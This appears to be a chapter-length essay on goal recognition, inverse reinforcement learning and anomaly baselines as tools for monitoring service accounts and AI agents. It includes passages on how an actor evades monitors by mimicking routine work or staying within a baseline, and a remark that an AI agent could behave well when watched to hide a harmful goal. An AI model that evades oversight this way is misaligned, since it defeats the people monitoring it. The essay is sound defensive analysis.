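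Exact costs are also slow to compute. The planner that guaranteed a lowest-cost plan averaged up to 35 minutes per block-stacking problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but its costs were often wrong, so it missed the true goal in about a quarter of the block-stacking problems even when given every action. On the intrusion problems, it was as accurate as the slow planner and took four to six seconds.

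In four of the six sets, including intrusion, the actions came from optimal plans, so the actor was as efficient as possible, which is the best case for the formula. All the tests also gave every goal the same prior. If we did that with the customer records, the posterior for theft after the fourth action would be 89 per cent instead of 0.8 per cent.

### Landmarks

Running a planner twice for every goal takes a lot of computation. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) avoid this in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* by using landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must be true, or an action that must happen, at some point in every plan for a goal. To put block A on block B, for example, an actor has to be holding A while nothing is on top of B. Some landmarks are alternatives, so getting a file out of a building might require either a network connection or a portable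 disk.

Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but a program can find many of them quickly by assuming that actions never undo anything. It needs to do this only once for each problem. The simplest recogniser then calculates the share of each goal's landmarks that the actor has reached. A refined version gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share, since reaching one is better evidence of which goal the actor has.

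For the customer records, the backup has two landmarks: the account has read the table, and a compressed file is in storage. Theft has both of these and a third, that the file is outside the company. After three actions, the backup scores 100 per cent and theft scores 67. After the file leaves the company, both score 100. The recogniser never lowers a goal's score for extra actions, so it ignores the fact that a backup didn't require sending the file anywhere. It also uses no priors, so it cannot account for how common backups are. The cost-difference method accounts for both extra actions and priors, which is probably worth the additional computation when one goal's requirements include all of another's.

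Landmarks can also help a defender who doesn't yet know the goal. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) describes a fugitive who must call an accomplice from a public phone before leaving a city by bus, train or plane. Because every escape depends on the call, the police don't need to know which station she is heading for if they can tap the phones in time. A company can use the same idea only if it finds a landmark that the harmful goals share and the legitimate ones don't. Reading the customer table doesn't qualify, because blocking it would also stop the backup.

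The same reasoning can guide the choice of what to monitor. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, an observer can place a single sensor on a map where an actor is heading for one of two destinations. A sensor on the stretch that both routes share will probably go off, but will reveal little about which destination the actor has chosen. A sensor on a stretch that only one route uses is more informative, because even if it doesn't go off, that is evidence for the other destination. A company that can log only one kind of event in detail would therefore learn more from outgoing connections than from reads of the table.

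### Actors who make mistakes

The cost-difference formula allows for some wasted actions, but it fails when someone's actions make their own goal unreachable. Suppose an engineer starts a migration and deletes a password that the next step needs. No plan that completes the migration can include what she did, so the cost of including it is infinite. The likelihood of her actions given that goal is therefore zero, and the recogniser would rule out the goal she actually has.

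*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an actor that plans only a little way ahead. The actor searches for a plan until it reaches a partly random limit on effort, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then plans again. It may use its only key on the nearest door and find out too late that it needed the key elsewhere.

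The recogniser, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When a new action arrives, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action and less to the others. It extends a guess only when the partial plan runs out or events depart from it, so it doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance. It can update its answer after each action, as a monitor would need to.

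The table shows how often it ranked the true goal first.

| Test problems | Candidate goals | After 25% of the trace | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | 3 | 53% | 56% | 67% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Block-stacking | 5 | 78% | 84% | 91% |
| Network intrusion | 20 | 65% | 87% | 87% |

Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time on the intrusion problems. A rival method, which treats mistakes as random slips in single actions, did no better because its calculations didn't finish. A version of that method that was given the traces beforehand reached 100 per cent, but a monitor cannot have the traces in advance.

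Much of the test data came from the same model of a short-sighted planner that the recogniser assumes, which makes the task easier. The researchers therefore also had five people play the games. With three-quarters of each trace visible, the recogniser's accuracy was 79 per cent for doors and keys and 73 per cent for block-stacking. They also asked eight people to guess the goals in ten traces, six of which showed poor or failed plans. The recogniser's probabilities correlated with the average human guess at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the rival. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the model partly captures how people plan and how they infer each other's goals.

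### Which attack, or whether there is an attack

Researchers have applied goal recognition to computer intrusions since at least 2001, when Geib and Goldman published the method for hostile actors described earlier. Ramírez and Geffner later converted Geib and Goldman's library of attacks into a planning problem by hand, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took their intrusion test from that version. The problem has become a standard test, and the accuracies above look encouraging for network monitoring.

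But the test is easier than the task a company's monitor faces. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, each of the 20 candidate goals is a set of attacks, such as vandalism or data theft, on up to ten servers, and none is a backup or a migration. A recogniser that is right 87 per cent of the time on this test can distinguish one attack from another once somebody has established that there is an attack. We can't infer from this result how often it would mistake routine work for an attack, because the traces contain no routine work.

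Security teams can also get their description of possible attacks from an attack graph, which maps the ways an intruder could move from one weakness in a network to the next. They then don't have to write a plan library by hand, and each route on the graph ends at something an attacker might want. The graph is most useful against an intruder who exploits weaknesses. A thief who already controls the service account may not need them, because the account has permission to read and send the customer records.

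### Language models as goal recognisers

Language models are trained on many accounts of backups, deliveries and thefts, so they may be able to recognise goals without a hand-written library or a planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, tested this on formal planning problems, with no task-specific training or examples ("zero-shot"). The researchers gave each model a description of the available actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and some of the actor's actions, and asked it to divide a probability of 1 among the goals. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest probability, alone or tied.

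They tested two commercial models from OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and two smaller models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. They also ran the landmark method of Pereira and colleagues for comparison. The table shows the percentage of problems each got right, averaged over four problem sets.

| Share of actions shown | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
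| Landmarks | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 |

When few actions had been observed, the language models benefited from naming several possible goals. Given a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method named 1.3. If we divide the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals named, the landmark method scores 39 per cent and GPT-OSS scores 28 per cent. The landmark method took about three seconds per problem and GPT-OSS about two minutes, although GPT-OSS was running on modest local hardware.

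GPT-4o did no better with the whole trace than with a tenth of it. The researchers conclude that it relied on what usually happens in such problems rather than on what the actor had done. That would be a serious fault in a monitor. If reading, compressing and storing a file usually means a backup, such a monitor would keep answering "backup" even after the file had been sent to an outside address.

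The paper also reports that performance falls as plans get longer and the number of candidate goals grows. The commercial models fit this pattern well. Two of the problem sets, one about truck deliveries and one about robots moving containers at a dock, had about seven candidate goals each, but complete plans averaged 22 actions in the delivery set and 52 in the dock set. When given every action, GPT-5.4 was right on 96 per cent of the delivery problems and 54 per cent of the dock problems. GPT-OSS, however, dropped only from 100 to 93 per cent, and it did worst on the simplest set, which had two goals and plans of about five actions. GPT-OSS wrote roughly six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, and this extra working may explain part of the difference.

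The models' explanations showed how they went wrong. GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. In one problem, GPT-5.4 was given every action and still worked out the wrong final order for a stack of ten blocks. Qwen often returned nothing at all. All four models tended to neglect goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first one. Anyone using a language model this way could shuffle the list, ask several times and compare the answers. The prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the reverse order would help.

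### Does a general-purpose agent meet the assumptions?

Pozanco and colleagues list the usual assumptions. The observer has a list of possible goals that includes the true one, knows what the actor can do, and expects the actor to follow an efficient or nearly efficient plan. The actor's goal also stays the same throughout. A service account that only makes backups comes close to meeting all of these assumptions, while an AI agent that takes requests from a whole company may meet none of them.

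**Goal recognition needs a known set of goals**, but people can ask a general-purpose agent for almost anything, so no list will be complete. If the true goal is missing, the recogniser divides its probability among the listed goals. Suppose the list for the customer records leaves out migration, which happens one night in a hundred and also requires sending the file outside. If the fourth action is as likely under migration as under theft, adding migration to the list makes it ten times as probable as theft, at 7.4 per cent compared with 0.7. (More computation can't distinguish two goals that predict the same actions, as the next section explains.) A company could list the few harmful goals it cares about and add "some other job", but a planner can't find the optimal plan for an unspecified job. The company would need another way to estimate how likely the trace is under ordinary work.

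The planner needs a model of the domain that describes what each action requires and changes. Writing one is feasible for an agent with ten well-defined tools, such as tools for looking up an order or issuing a refund. But an agent with a shell can write and run a new program whose effects nobody has described. Pereira developed recognisers for incomplete models, in which some requirements and effects are marked only as possible. They stayed accurate at most of the levels of incompleteness he tested. However, he made these models by removing details from complete ones, so the observer still had a list of every action, which it wouldn't have for an agent with a shell.

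**Near-efficient action.** An agent looking for a bug may open thirty files and need only two of them. The observer can allow for this by lowering b, but the actions then reveal less about the agent's goal. With b = 0.1, sending the customer file outside would raise the probability of theft only from 0.1 to 0.13 per cent. The model of a planner with a limited budget better fits an agent that tries something, fails and tries again. Neither approach handles a thief who also considers the risk of getting caught, because the planner counts only steps. Such a thief may take a long detour because it looks like routine work.

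An agent that fixes a bug, drafts an invoice and pulls a sales report within an hour has three goals, and its trace mixes the actions for all of them. A recogniser that follows Kautz's preference for as few plans as possible would tend to look for a single explanation for all three. Ramírez and Geffner's method can treat a combination of goals as one larger goal, which is difficult with library methods. But ten possible goals give 1,023 combinations and twenty give more than a million, and each combination needs two runs of the planner.

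A company could avoid this by splitting the trace at each new request and analysing each piece separately. That works for honest users, whose requests each have their own purpose. But if a user has divided a theft into separate requests, this separates the steps that the recogniser would need to analyse together.

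## When the same actions fit several objectives

An observer may be unable to tell which goal an actor has because its actions fit more than one, even with a complete list of candidate goals, an accurate description of every action and a log without gaps. In the easiest cases, the actor's next step is enough to identify the goal. In harder ones, the observer has to change the actor's surroundings and see what it does. If the actor may also be irrational, even complete knowledge of its behaviour is not enough to determine its goal.

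### How far an actor can get before its goal shows

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) proposes a measure of the mildest form of the problem. The paper calls a run of actions non-distinctive if it could be the start of an optimal plan for at least two different goals. The length of the longest such run is the system's worst-case distinctiveness. Despite the name, a high value is bad, because an actor can take many actions before anyone can tell which goal it is pursuing.

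Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. A passenger bound for either gate can walk four steps straight ahead without lengthening the journey, and only then has to turn left or right. The hall's worst-case distinctiveness is therefore four.

For the customer records, backup, migration, report and theft can all begin with the same three log entries: a read, a compression and a write to storage. If the log records only that a file left the company, and not where it went, migration and theft also share a fourth entry.

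Keren and colleagues prove that once an optimal actor has taken more actions than the worst-case distinctiveness, at most one goal still fits its actions. The guarantee doesn't help with the backup, which ends after exactly three actions and so never exceeds the worst-case distinctiveness.

Keren and colleagues find the value without listing every optimal plan for every goal, which is slow. They give a planner two imaginary actors with different goals and a small discount for every step the actors take together. The discount leads the planner to keep the pair together for as long as it can, but is too small to make either actor leave a shortest route. The number of steps before they separate is the value for that pair of goals, and the highest value for any pair is the value for the whole system.

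### Redesigning the system

The same paper describes how to lower the value by removing actions without making any goal harder to reach. In the airport, one barrier in front of the entrance lowers it from four to zero, because passengers have to turn left or right at once. The walk to each gate is no longer than before.

Easy improvements like these are not always available. Keren and colleagues tried their better search method on 710 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It found an improvement in 47 per cent of one set of navigation puzzles and 21 per cent of another, but in only 14 per cent of the delivery problems and 9 per cent of the block-stacking problems.

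A company could redesign the handling of its customer records in stages.

| Change | Longest shared run | Goals that share it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | All four |
| Backups get their own storage area, which cannot send files out | 3 | Migration, report and theft |
| Migrations and reports get their own restricted areas too | 2 | All four |
| Each legitimate job also gets its own export program | 0 | None |

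Separate storage for backups does not lower the value by itself, because the measure takes the worst pair of goals and the other three goals still share three actions. It does make a backup easier to tell from a theft, since a thief's shortest route no longer includes a write to the backup area. If migrations and reports also have their own areas, a thief has to use the company's general storage, and the third action reveals the theft. The last change replaces reading, compressing and storing with a single export for each job, which can write only to that job's area. A theft would then have to start with a plain read of the table, which no legitimate job does.

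The measure treats all pairs of goals alike, so a backup that looks like a report counts as just as bad as a backup that looks like a theft. A security team could reasonably take the maximum over only the pairs that include a harmful goal. The team could also drop the condition that no goal becomes harder to reach, since it would be happy to make theft harder.

These figures assume that the thief takes a shortest route. Keren, Gal and Karpas's 2020 survey *Goal Recognition Design* describes later work on actors who take detours to hide their goal. In the airport, a passenger willing to walk four extra steps can follow a shortest path to the wrong gate and only then reveal the true destination. The single barrier no longer works, and the airport needs a longer one. Similarly, a thief at the company could write the file to the backup area first and then write a second copy to general storage.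 This takes one extra action, and his first three actions again match a backup.

People who aren't hiding their goals also take detours. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024), Kasumba, Yu and colleagues paid 200 people to move through small grids towards assigned squares. A model that assumed they took a shortest path predicted 71 per cent of their moves, and one trained on other players' moves predicted 84 per cent. The researchers then redesigned 30 grids using each model and recruited another 200 people. The redesign based on the trained model made people's goals the easiest to infer. This method relies on behaviour staying the same over time, which is a reasonable assumption for a navigation game but not for an AI agent whose workload changes every week.

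Redesign therefore suits accounts with a few fixed jobs. An agent with a shell is useful because it can reach the same result in many ways, so each one the company blocks makes the agent less useful.

### Many rewards behind one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an actor's behaviour, without a list of candidate goals. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the method looks for one under which the actor's behaviour gets the highest total. This allows for objectives that come in degrees. For example, an actor may want a copy of the records but prefer not to use much storage.

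The behaviour is rarely consistent with only one reward function. Suppose the account reads, compresses and stores the records every night, and a firewall prevents it from sending anything outside. At least four reward functions make this behaviour optimal.

| Reward for a stored copy | Reward for a copy outside the company | What the account would do without the firewall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Store the copy, as before |
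| 20 | 0 | Store the copy, as before |
| 10 | 50 | Send the copy out |
| 0 | 0 | Anything, since nothing matters to it |

Ng and Russell noted the problem in 2000, in one of the first papers on the method. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that early methods chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin. That rule produces an answer, but the behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer it. In the table's example, the rule would not justify an investigator in believing that the account has no interest in sending the copy out.

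Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished two sources of the ambiguity. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the actor prefers, so an observer can ignore the difference between 10 and 20. Whether an account would send the copy out does matter, but an observer can find out by removing the firewall. In general, an observer who could watch an optimal actor in every possible environment could work out its reward function, except for the scale and starting point.

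In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that that result requires an observer who sees everything and can design the environments, and an actor that maximises its reward perfectly, including in every new environment. They consider these strong conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They also cite Skalse and Abate (2023) on two further difficulties. The observer may have the wrong model of how the actor chooses, and the behaviour may not be enough to determine the reward.

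### When the actor may be irrational

The firewall test works only if the account is good at achieving its objective. An account whose objective was to send the records out, but which was too badly programmed to detect the opening, would behave like a legitimate backup. An observer inferring a reward from behaviour therefore also needs to know how the actor turns rewards into actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this second unknown the planner. It is broader than the planning programs of the previous section, because it includes every bias and mistake that the actor makes. If R is the actor's reward function and p its planner, then p(R) is the behaviour that results. A pair is compatible with the observed behaviour π if

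p(R) = π.

Even an observer who knew what the actor would do in every situation, which no trace could reveal, could not rule out any reward function from the behaviour alone. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and still produces the actor's policy π.

Nobody would seriously propose such a planner, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual response, preferring the simplest explanation, does not help to rule it out. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The table applies their argument to the account that stores a copy every night.

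| How the account chooses | What it values |
|---|---|
| It finds an efficient way to get what it values | A safe copy of the records |
| It runs its fixed steps whatever it values | Nothing |
| It takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | Taking exactly the actions that it takes |
| It takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward | Taking any actions except those |
| It finds an efficient way to get the opposite of what it values | Having no copy of the records |

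The first row gives the explanation most people would accept. The paper calls the next three degenerate. Each consists of a description of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. No compatible pair can be much shorter than that, because applying the planner to the reward has to reproduce the behaviour, so a program for the pair is nearly a program for the behaviour. The degenerate explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

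The last row reverses both parts of the first. An actor that wants no copy and always works against its own wishes behaves just like one that wants a copy and works towards it. The two reversals add very little code, so the explanations are about equally simple. An observer who relied on simplicity alone could not tell whether the actor wanted the outcome or wanted to avoid it.

One weak point is that an explanation's complexity depends on the programming language used to write it, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes only one character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. This seems fair, although they admit that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language.

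The other is their conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. This is plausible for people. A full account of a shopper's planner would have to include how much an irrelevant number sways the price she will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and across cultures, about which choices are rational. None of this applies to a backup script, whose sensible explanation may be nearly as short as the degenerate ones. But the reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it fits the script's actions as well as it fits a person's.

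The previous section's methods avoid this problem by assuming that actors prefer lower-cost plans. If b in the cost-difference formula were −1 instead of 1, reversing that preference, sending the customer file to an outside address would be about 19 times as likely under backup as under theft. The recogniser excludes negative values of b by a prior assumption, not on evidence from the trace.

### Assumptions, experiments and forecasts

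Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can infer preferences only by adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what actors are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, and since the theorem applies to them too, they must already share such assumptions.

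Researchers often assume that actors choose better options more often and make random mistakes. This works well for some data, but it fails when someone keeps making the same mistake, because the recogniser starts to treat the mistake as something the person wants. Other researchers assume particular biases, such as a tendency to look only a few steps ahead, and infer the strength of the bias along with the preferences. This is sensible when the observer understands the actor's faults, but the observer may not know which faults to expect from an AI agent.

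The observer could instead watch the actor in more environments, which removes the ambiguity that the firewall created. Keren and colleagues' survey describes a system by Bisson and colleagues (2011) in which the observer changes a feature of the environment to provoke an opponent into revealing its intentions. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) takes a related approach, looking for incentives that make different types of actor behave differently. A company could briefly allow the service account to send files to outside addresses and watch for an attempt, which an impatient thief might make but a backup program never would.

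But more environments cannot separate the first and last rows of the table above, because an actor that works against reversed wishes makes the same choices in every environment as one that pursues the original wishes. Experiments therefore still depend on an assumption about competence. A thief who suspects a test can also pass up the opening, in which case the company learns nothing from his behaviour in the test.

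A company might also try only to predict what the account will do, without finding its true objective. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by a co-author of the Occam's razor paper, compares two physical theories that make identical predictions. Their relative probability makes no practical difference, because either one can be used to make a forecast. Likewise, if two explanations of an account lead to the same prediction about whether it will send the customer file out, a security team that only wants to stop the file leaving doesn't need to choose between them.

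This is probably the best answer for much security work, but it has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations make the same predictions because each reproduces behaviour that the observer already knows in full. A security team has only a trace, and explanations that fit the same past actions may predict different future ones. Choosing between them again requires assumptions about the actor. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that inferences from behaviour become less reliable when an actor's beliefs about the world are wrong or when conditions change.

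Forecasts are also not enough for anyone who has to act on the objective itself. An assistant helping the account's owner needs to know whether the owner wants a copy or wants to avoid one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the assistant does, under at least one of them it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

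### Orders that a trader does not want filled

Whether an order counts as spoofing also depends on the objective, because the law forbids placing an order with the intention of cancelling it. Suppose a trading program places several orders, none of which looks wrong on its own. It offers to sell ten contracts just above the market price, then bids to buy several hundred. The bids suggest strong demand, the price rises, and someone accepts the small offer. The program then cancels the bids.

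Suppose that over several months, other traders fill 40 per cent of the program's small orders and one in 500 of its large ones. The firm may have wanted to buy, in which case its program is very bad at buying, or it may have wanted to move the price without buying, in which case the program works very well. Both combinations of planner and reward fit the same orders. Most people would choose the second because they assume that a trading firm doesn't keep running a program that fails at its task, particularly if its small orders make money. The assumption is reasonable, but it comes from knowledge about firms, not from the list of orders.

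The cancellations could still have an innocent explanation. A firm that continually offers to buy and sell has to withdraw its orders whenever prices move, and it may cancel nearly all of them. An investigator could check whether the program cancels small orders as readily as large ones, and whether other fast traders have similar cancellation records. Each comparison can rule out some explanations in which the program works properly and isn't meant to deceive.

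The program's source code would be much stronger evidence. If it cancels the large bids as soon as anybody starts to fill them, it contains a rule that a buyer would have no obvious reason to write. The code also shows what the program would do in situations that never arose, which the investigator could otherwise only guess from the trades. The rule could still be a programmer's mistake, so the investigator would also want the instructions that the firm gave the programmer. If the firm asked for orders that would act as decoys, that request is evidence of its purpose that doesn't depend on interpreting the trades.

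### Does an AI agent have one objective to find?

An AI agent built on a language model has no source code of this kind. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, with no explicit rule for when it will cancel an order or copy a file. The agent also may not have a single stable objective. The user's prompt gives it a task, but training may have given it other tendencies that appear only in some settings.

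Arghal and colleagues tested this in a setting where they knew the right answer. They used GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models from the goal-recognition test in the previous section, this time as the agent. It had to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time, and could see the whole grid as text. The researchers generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and ran the agent ten times on each.

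The agent chose an optimal move less often as the grids became larger and more cluttered. This could mean that it pursued the goal less consistently, or that it pursued it just as consistently but found the route harder to work out. We can't tell which from behaviour alone. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

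The researchers then added objects that looked like goals.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and a key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| There are two equally short routes, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without the key | 75.5% | – |

The agent fetched and used the key without trouble when it was needed. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in about one run in six, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally good, it took the key in two-thirds of the runs. The drop in success from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent is small for 100 pairs of runs and could be chance, but the agent's attraction to the key is hard to dismiss as chance.

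The agent may have valued reaching the square and, to a lesser extent, collecting keys. Or it may have valued only reaching the square and mistakenly treated keys as useful. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training to associate keys with progress in games, which is compatible with both explanations. A security team would face the same question if an agent opened a file of passwords while working on a requested sales report. The agent might be after the passwords, or it might open anything that looks important.

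The researchers also trained probes, small programs designed to read particular information from a model's internal activity. They used one to reconstruct how the model represented the grid before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed the walls.

This let the researchers compare the agent's moves with its apparent picture of the grid. On average, 82.5 per cent of the moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the reconstructed one. Those moves look like sensible steps by an agent with a blurred map. But some would match by luck, because the agent has only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. The 57.9 per cent figure therefore probably overstates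 the share of errors that the blurred map explains.

The model's internal plans were harder to recover. A probe could predict the model's next move 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent before. No probe could reliably predict a long sequence. The best result for five moves in a row was 7.3 per cent, far better than guessing but of little use for predicting where an agent is heading.

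Reading information from a model also doesn't prove that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer at the points the probes had read, the agent's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they altered all the layers together at certain positions in the text. They say the causal link between what they decoded and how the agent behaved is still unproven.

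The experiment covers one fairly small model and a toy task whose goal was stated outright in the prompt. An agent working in a company has vaguer instructions and many more possible distractions, and it may also have reasons to behave well while someone is watching. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with a harmful internal goal could behave acceptably when that serves the goal, so a clean trace would not rule the goal out. Their probes provide evidence beyond the trace, but using them requires access to the model's internal activity, and a company that rents an agent from a provider usually has only the trace.

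## Baselines, and how small departures add up

A company that has only the trace can check whether an account is behaving unusually, which is simpler than inferring its user's goal. This requires a baseline of the account's past behaviour, but no list of goals or description of what each action does. The baseline also provides an estimate of how likely a trace is under ordinary work, which the goal recognisers lacked. The drawback is that unusual behaviour is often harmless.

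### From user profiles to behaviour analytics

Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) describes a program that keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares new log entries with it, reports whatever doesn't fit and continually updates the profile. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) contrasts this approach with signature detection, in which somebody decides in advance what bad behaviour looks like. Profiles can in principle catch new kinds of attack, and abuses of legitimate access that are hard to write rules against. Some early systems combined the two approaches. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, describes a system that summarised each user's weekly activity on the Los Alamos National Laboratory network in a profile, then checked the profile against rules written by experts.

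In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built baselines for programs instead of people. They recorded system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file, and noted which calls followed which within a short window. They chose programs that run with full administrative rights because these can do the most damage and their behaviour is narrower and more stable than a person's.

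The same method would work on the service account. Suppose the nightly backup always reads, compresses and writes, and the baseline records which actions come one, two or three places after which others. The baseline then has three pairs: compress one place after read, write two places after read, and write one place after compress. If the account reads, compresses, writes and sends one night, three of the six pairs in the trace, those ending in "send", are missing from the baseline. If a thief leaves the file in storage instead of sending it, all the pairs in the trace are in the baseline.

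Forrest and colleagues tried this mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages, chosen to cover as many normal situations as possible, and these produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs. Then they attacked the program and counted the pairs that were not in the baseline. The table gives the results for a window of six calls.

| What sendmail was doing | Pairs missing from the baseline |
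|---|---|
| Delivering the normal test messages | 0% |
| Successful attack: adding text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Successful attack: overloading the error log (four runs) | 1.5–4.2% |
| Successful attack: misusing an old "decode" address | 0.3% |
| Two attacks that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Passing a message round in circles because two addresses forward to each other | 1.8% |

The mail loop is an accidental nuisance, but it departed from the baseline six times as much as the "decode" attack, so any threshold low enough to catch that attack would also flag the loop. The zero in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers kept adding unfamiliar pairs to the baseline until the normal messages produced none. They had not yet measured false alarms on a busy mail server. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest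 and Somayaji also collected normal behaviour by tracing programs while people used them.

User and entity behaviour analytics applies the idea to everyone and everything with an account at a company. The software reduces each day's log to features, such as how many records a person read, at what hours, and whether she used a folder for the first time. It compares each feature with her own history and her peers' behaviour, and combines the differences into a score.

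A payroll clerk might read 1,000 records a day on average, with a standard deviation of 100. If she reads 1,300 on the last day of the month, she is three standard deviations above her mean, which would happen by chance about once in 740 days. If the other payroll clerks also read about 1,300 that day, comparing her with them explains the increase. Comparison with peers also helps detect an employee who has been stealing since his first week, because his own history will never make the theft look unusual.

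*A Consensus-Bayesian Framework for Detecting Malicious Activity in Enterprise Directory Access Graphs* (Uppuluri, Noushad and Kumar, 2026) uses the groups that form around shared folders. For each folder, its model has weights for how strongly each person's use depends on each colleague's. In one example, three people use a folder and each depends equally on the other two. Later, the same three people still use the folder, but one person's weights have moved from 50 and 50 to 20 and 80. The model flags a folder if its weights as a whole have changed by more than a set amount. The change could come from someone preparing a theft or from two colleagues starting a project together. Uppuluri and colleagues tested the model only on simulated data, so how often each would be the reason is unknown.

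### From "unusual" to "harmful"

An analyst who treats an unusual trace as a sign of harm assumes that harmful behaviour usually departs from the baseline and that harmless behaviour usually doesn't, but either assumption can be wrong.

Harmless behaviour departs from the baseline when someone changes jobs, covers for a colleague or makes a mistake. Vaccaro's *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity*, an early Los Alamos report, listed serious human error alongside intrusion and malice as things an unusual log entry might indicate. A migration would also look strange for an account that has only made backups.

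Harmful behaviour can match the baseline too. The account that sends the customer file to an unauthorised contractor every Friday has that transfer in its baseline. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who logs in as another user, and one who steals a file just before a program restricts access to it, because the program makes its usual calls in both cases. An actor who knows the baseline can also deliberately stay within it, or shift it by introducing new behaviour gradually.

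A baseline estimates only how probable the behaviour is if nothing is wrong. The observer also needs to know how probable it would be if something were wrong. The payroll clerk would be equally far from her mean if she read 200 records in a day or 1,800. Both counts are extremely unlikely on an ordinary day, but a thief has little reason to read less than usual. Someone therefore has to specify roughly what harm would look like, such as more reading or new destinations, even if the method uses no explicit goals.

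### Adding up weak evidence

Once someone has specified what a theft would look like, the observer can compute a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if a theft is under way divided by its probability if not. The cost-difference method of goal recognition used the same ratio to calculate that sending the file outside raised the odds of theft eightfold. Most days give a ratio close to 1, which is almost no evidence, but the ratios for independent days multiply. It is easier to add their logarithms.

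Suppose the payroll clerk's daily totals are independent and follow a normal distribution, and that a theft would add 100 records a day. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a day on which she reads x records is then

(x − 1,050) / 100.

A day of 1,100 records scores 0.5 and a day of 1,000 scores −0.5. On average the score is negative while she is honest and positive once she is stealing.

Simply adding the scores from her first day would be a mistake. A year of honest work would bring the total to about −180, and she could then steal for almost a year before it returned to zero. The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the total go below zero. If S is yesterday's total, today's is

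max(0, S + today's score),

and the monitor raises an alert when the total reaches a threshold. If she reads 1,120, 1,090, 960 and 1,180 records on four days, the scores are 0.7, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.3, and the total goes from 0.7 to 1.1, 0.2 and 1.5. With a threshold of about 5, the test gives one false alarm per 1,000 days on average. None of these four days would look suspicious alone, and together they are still far from an alert.

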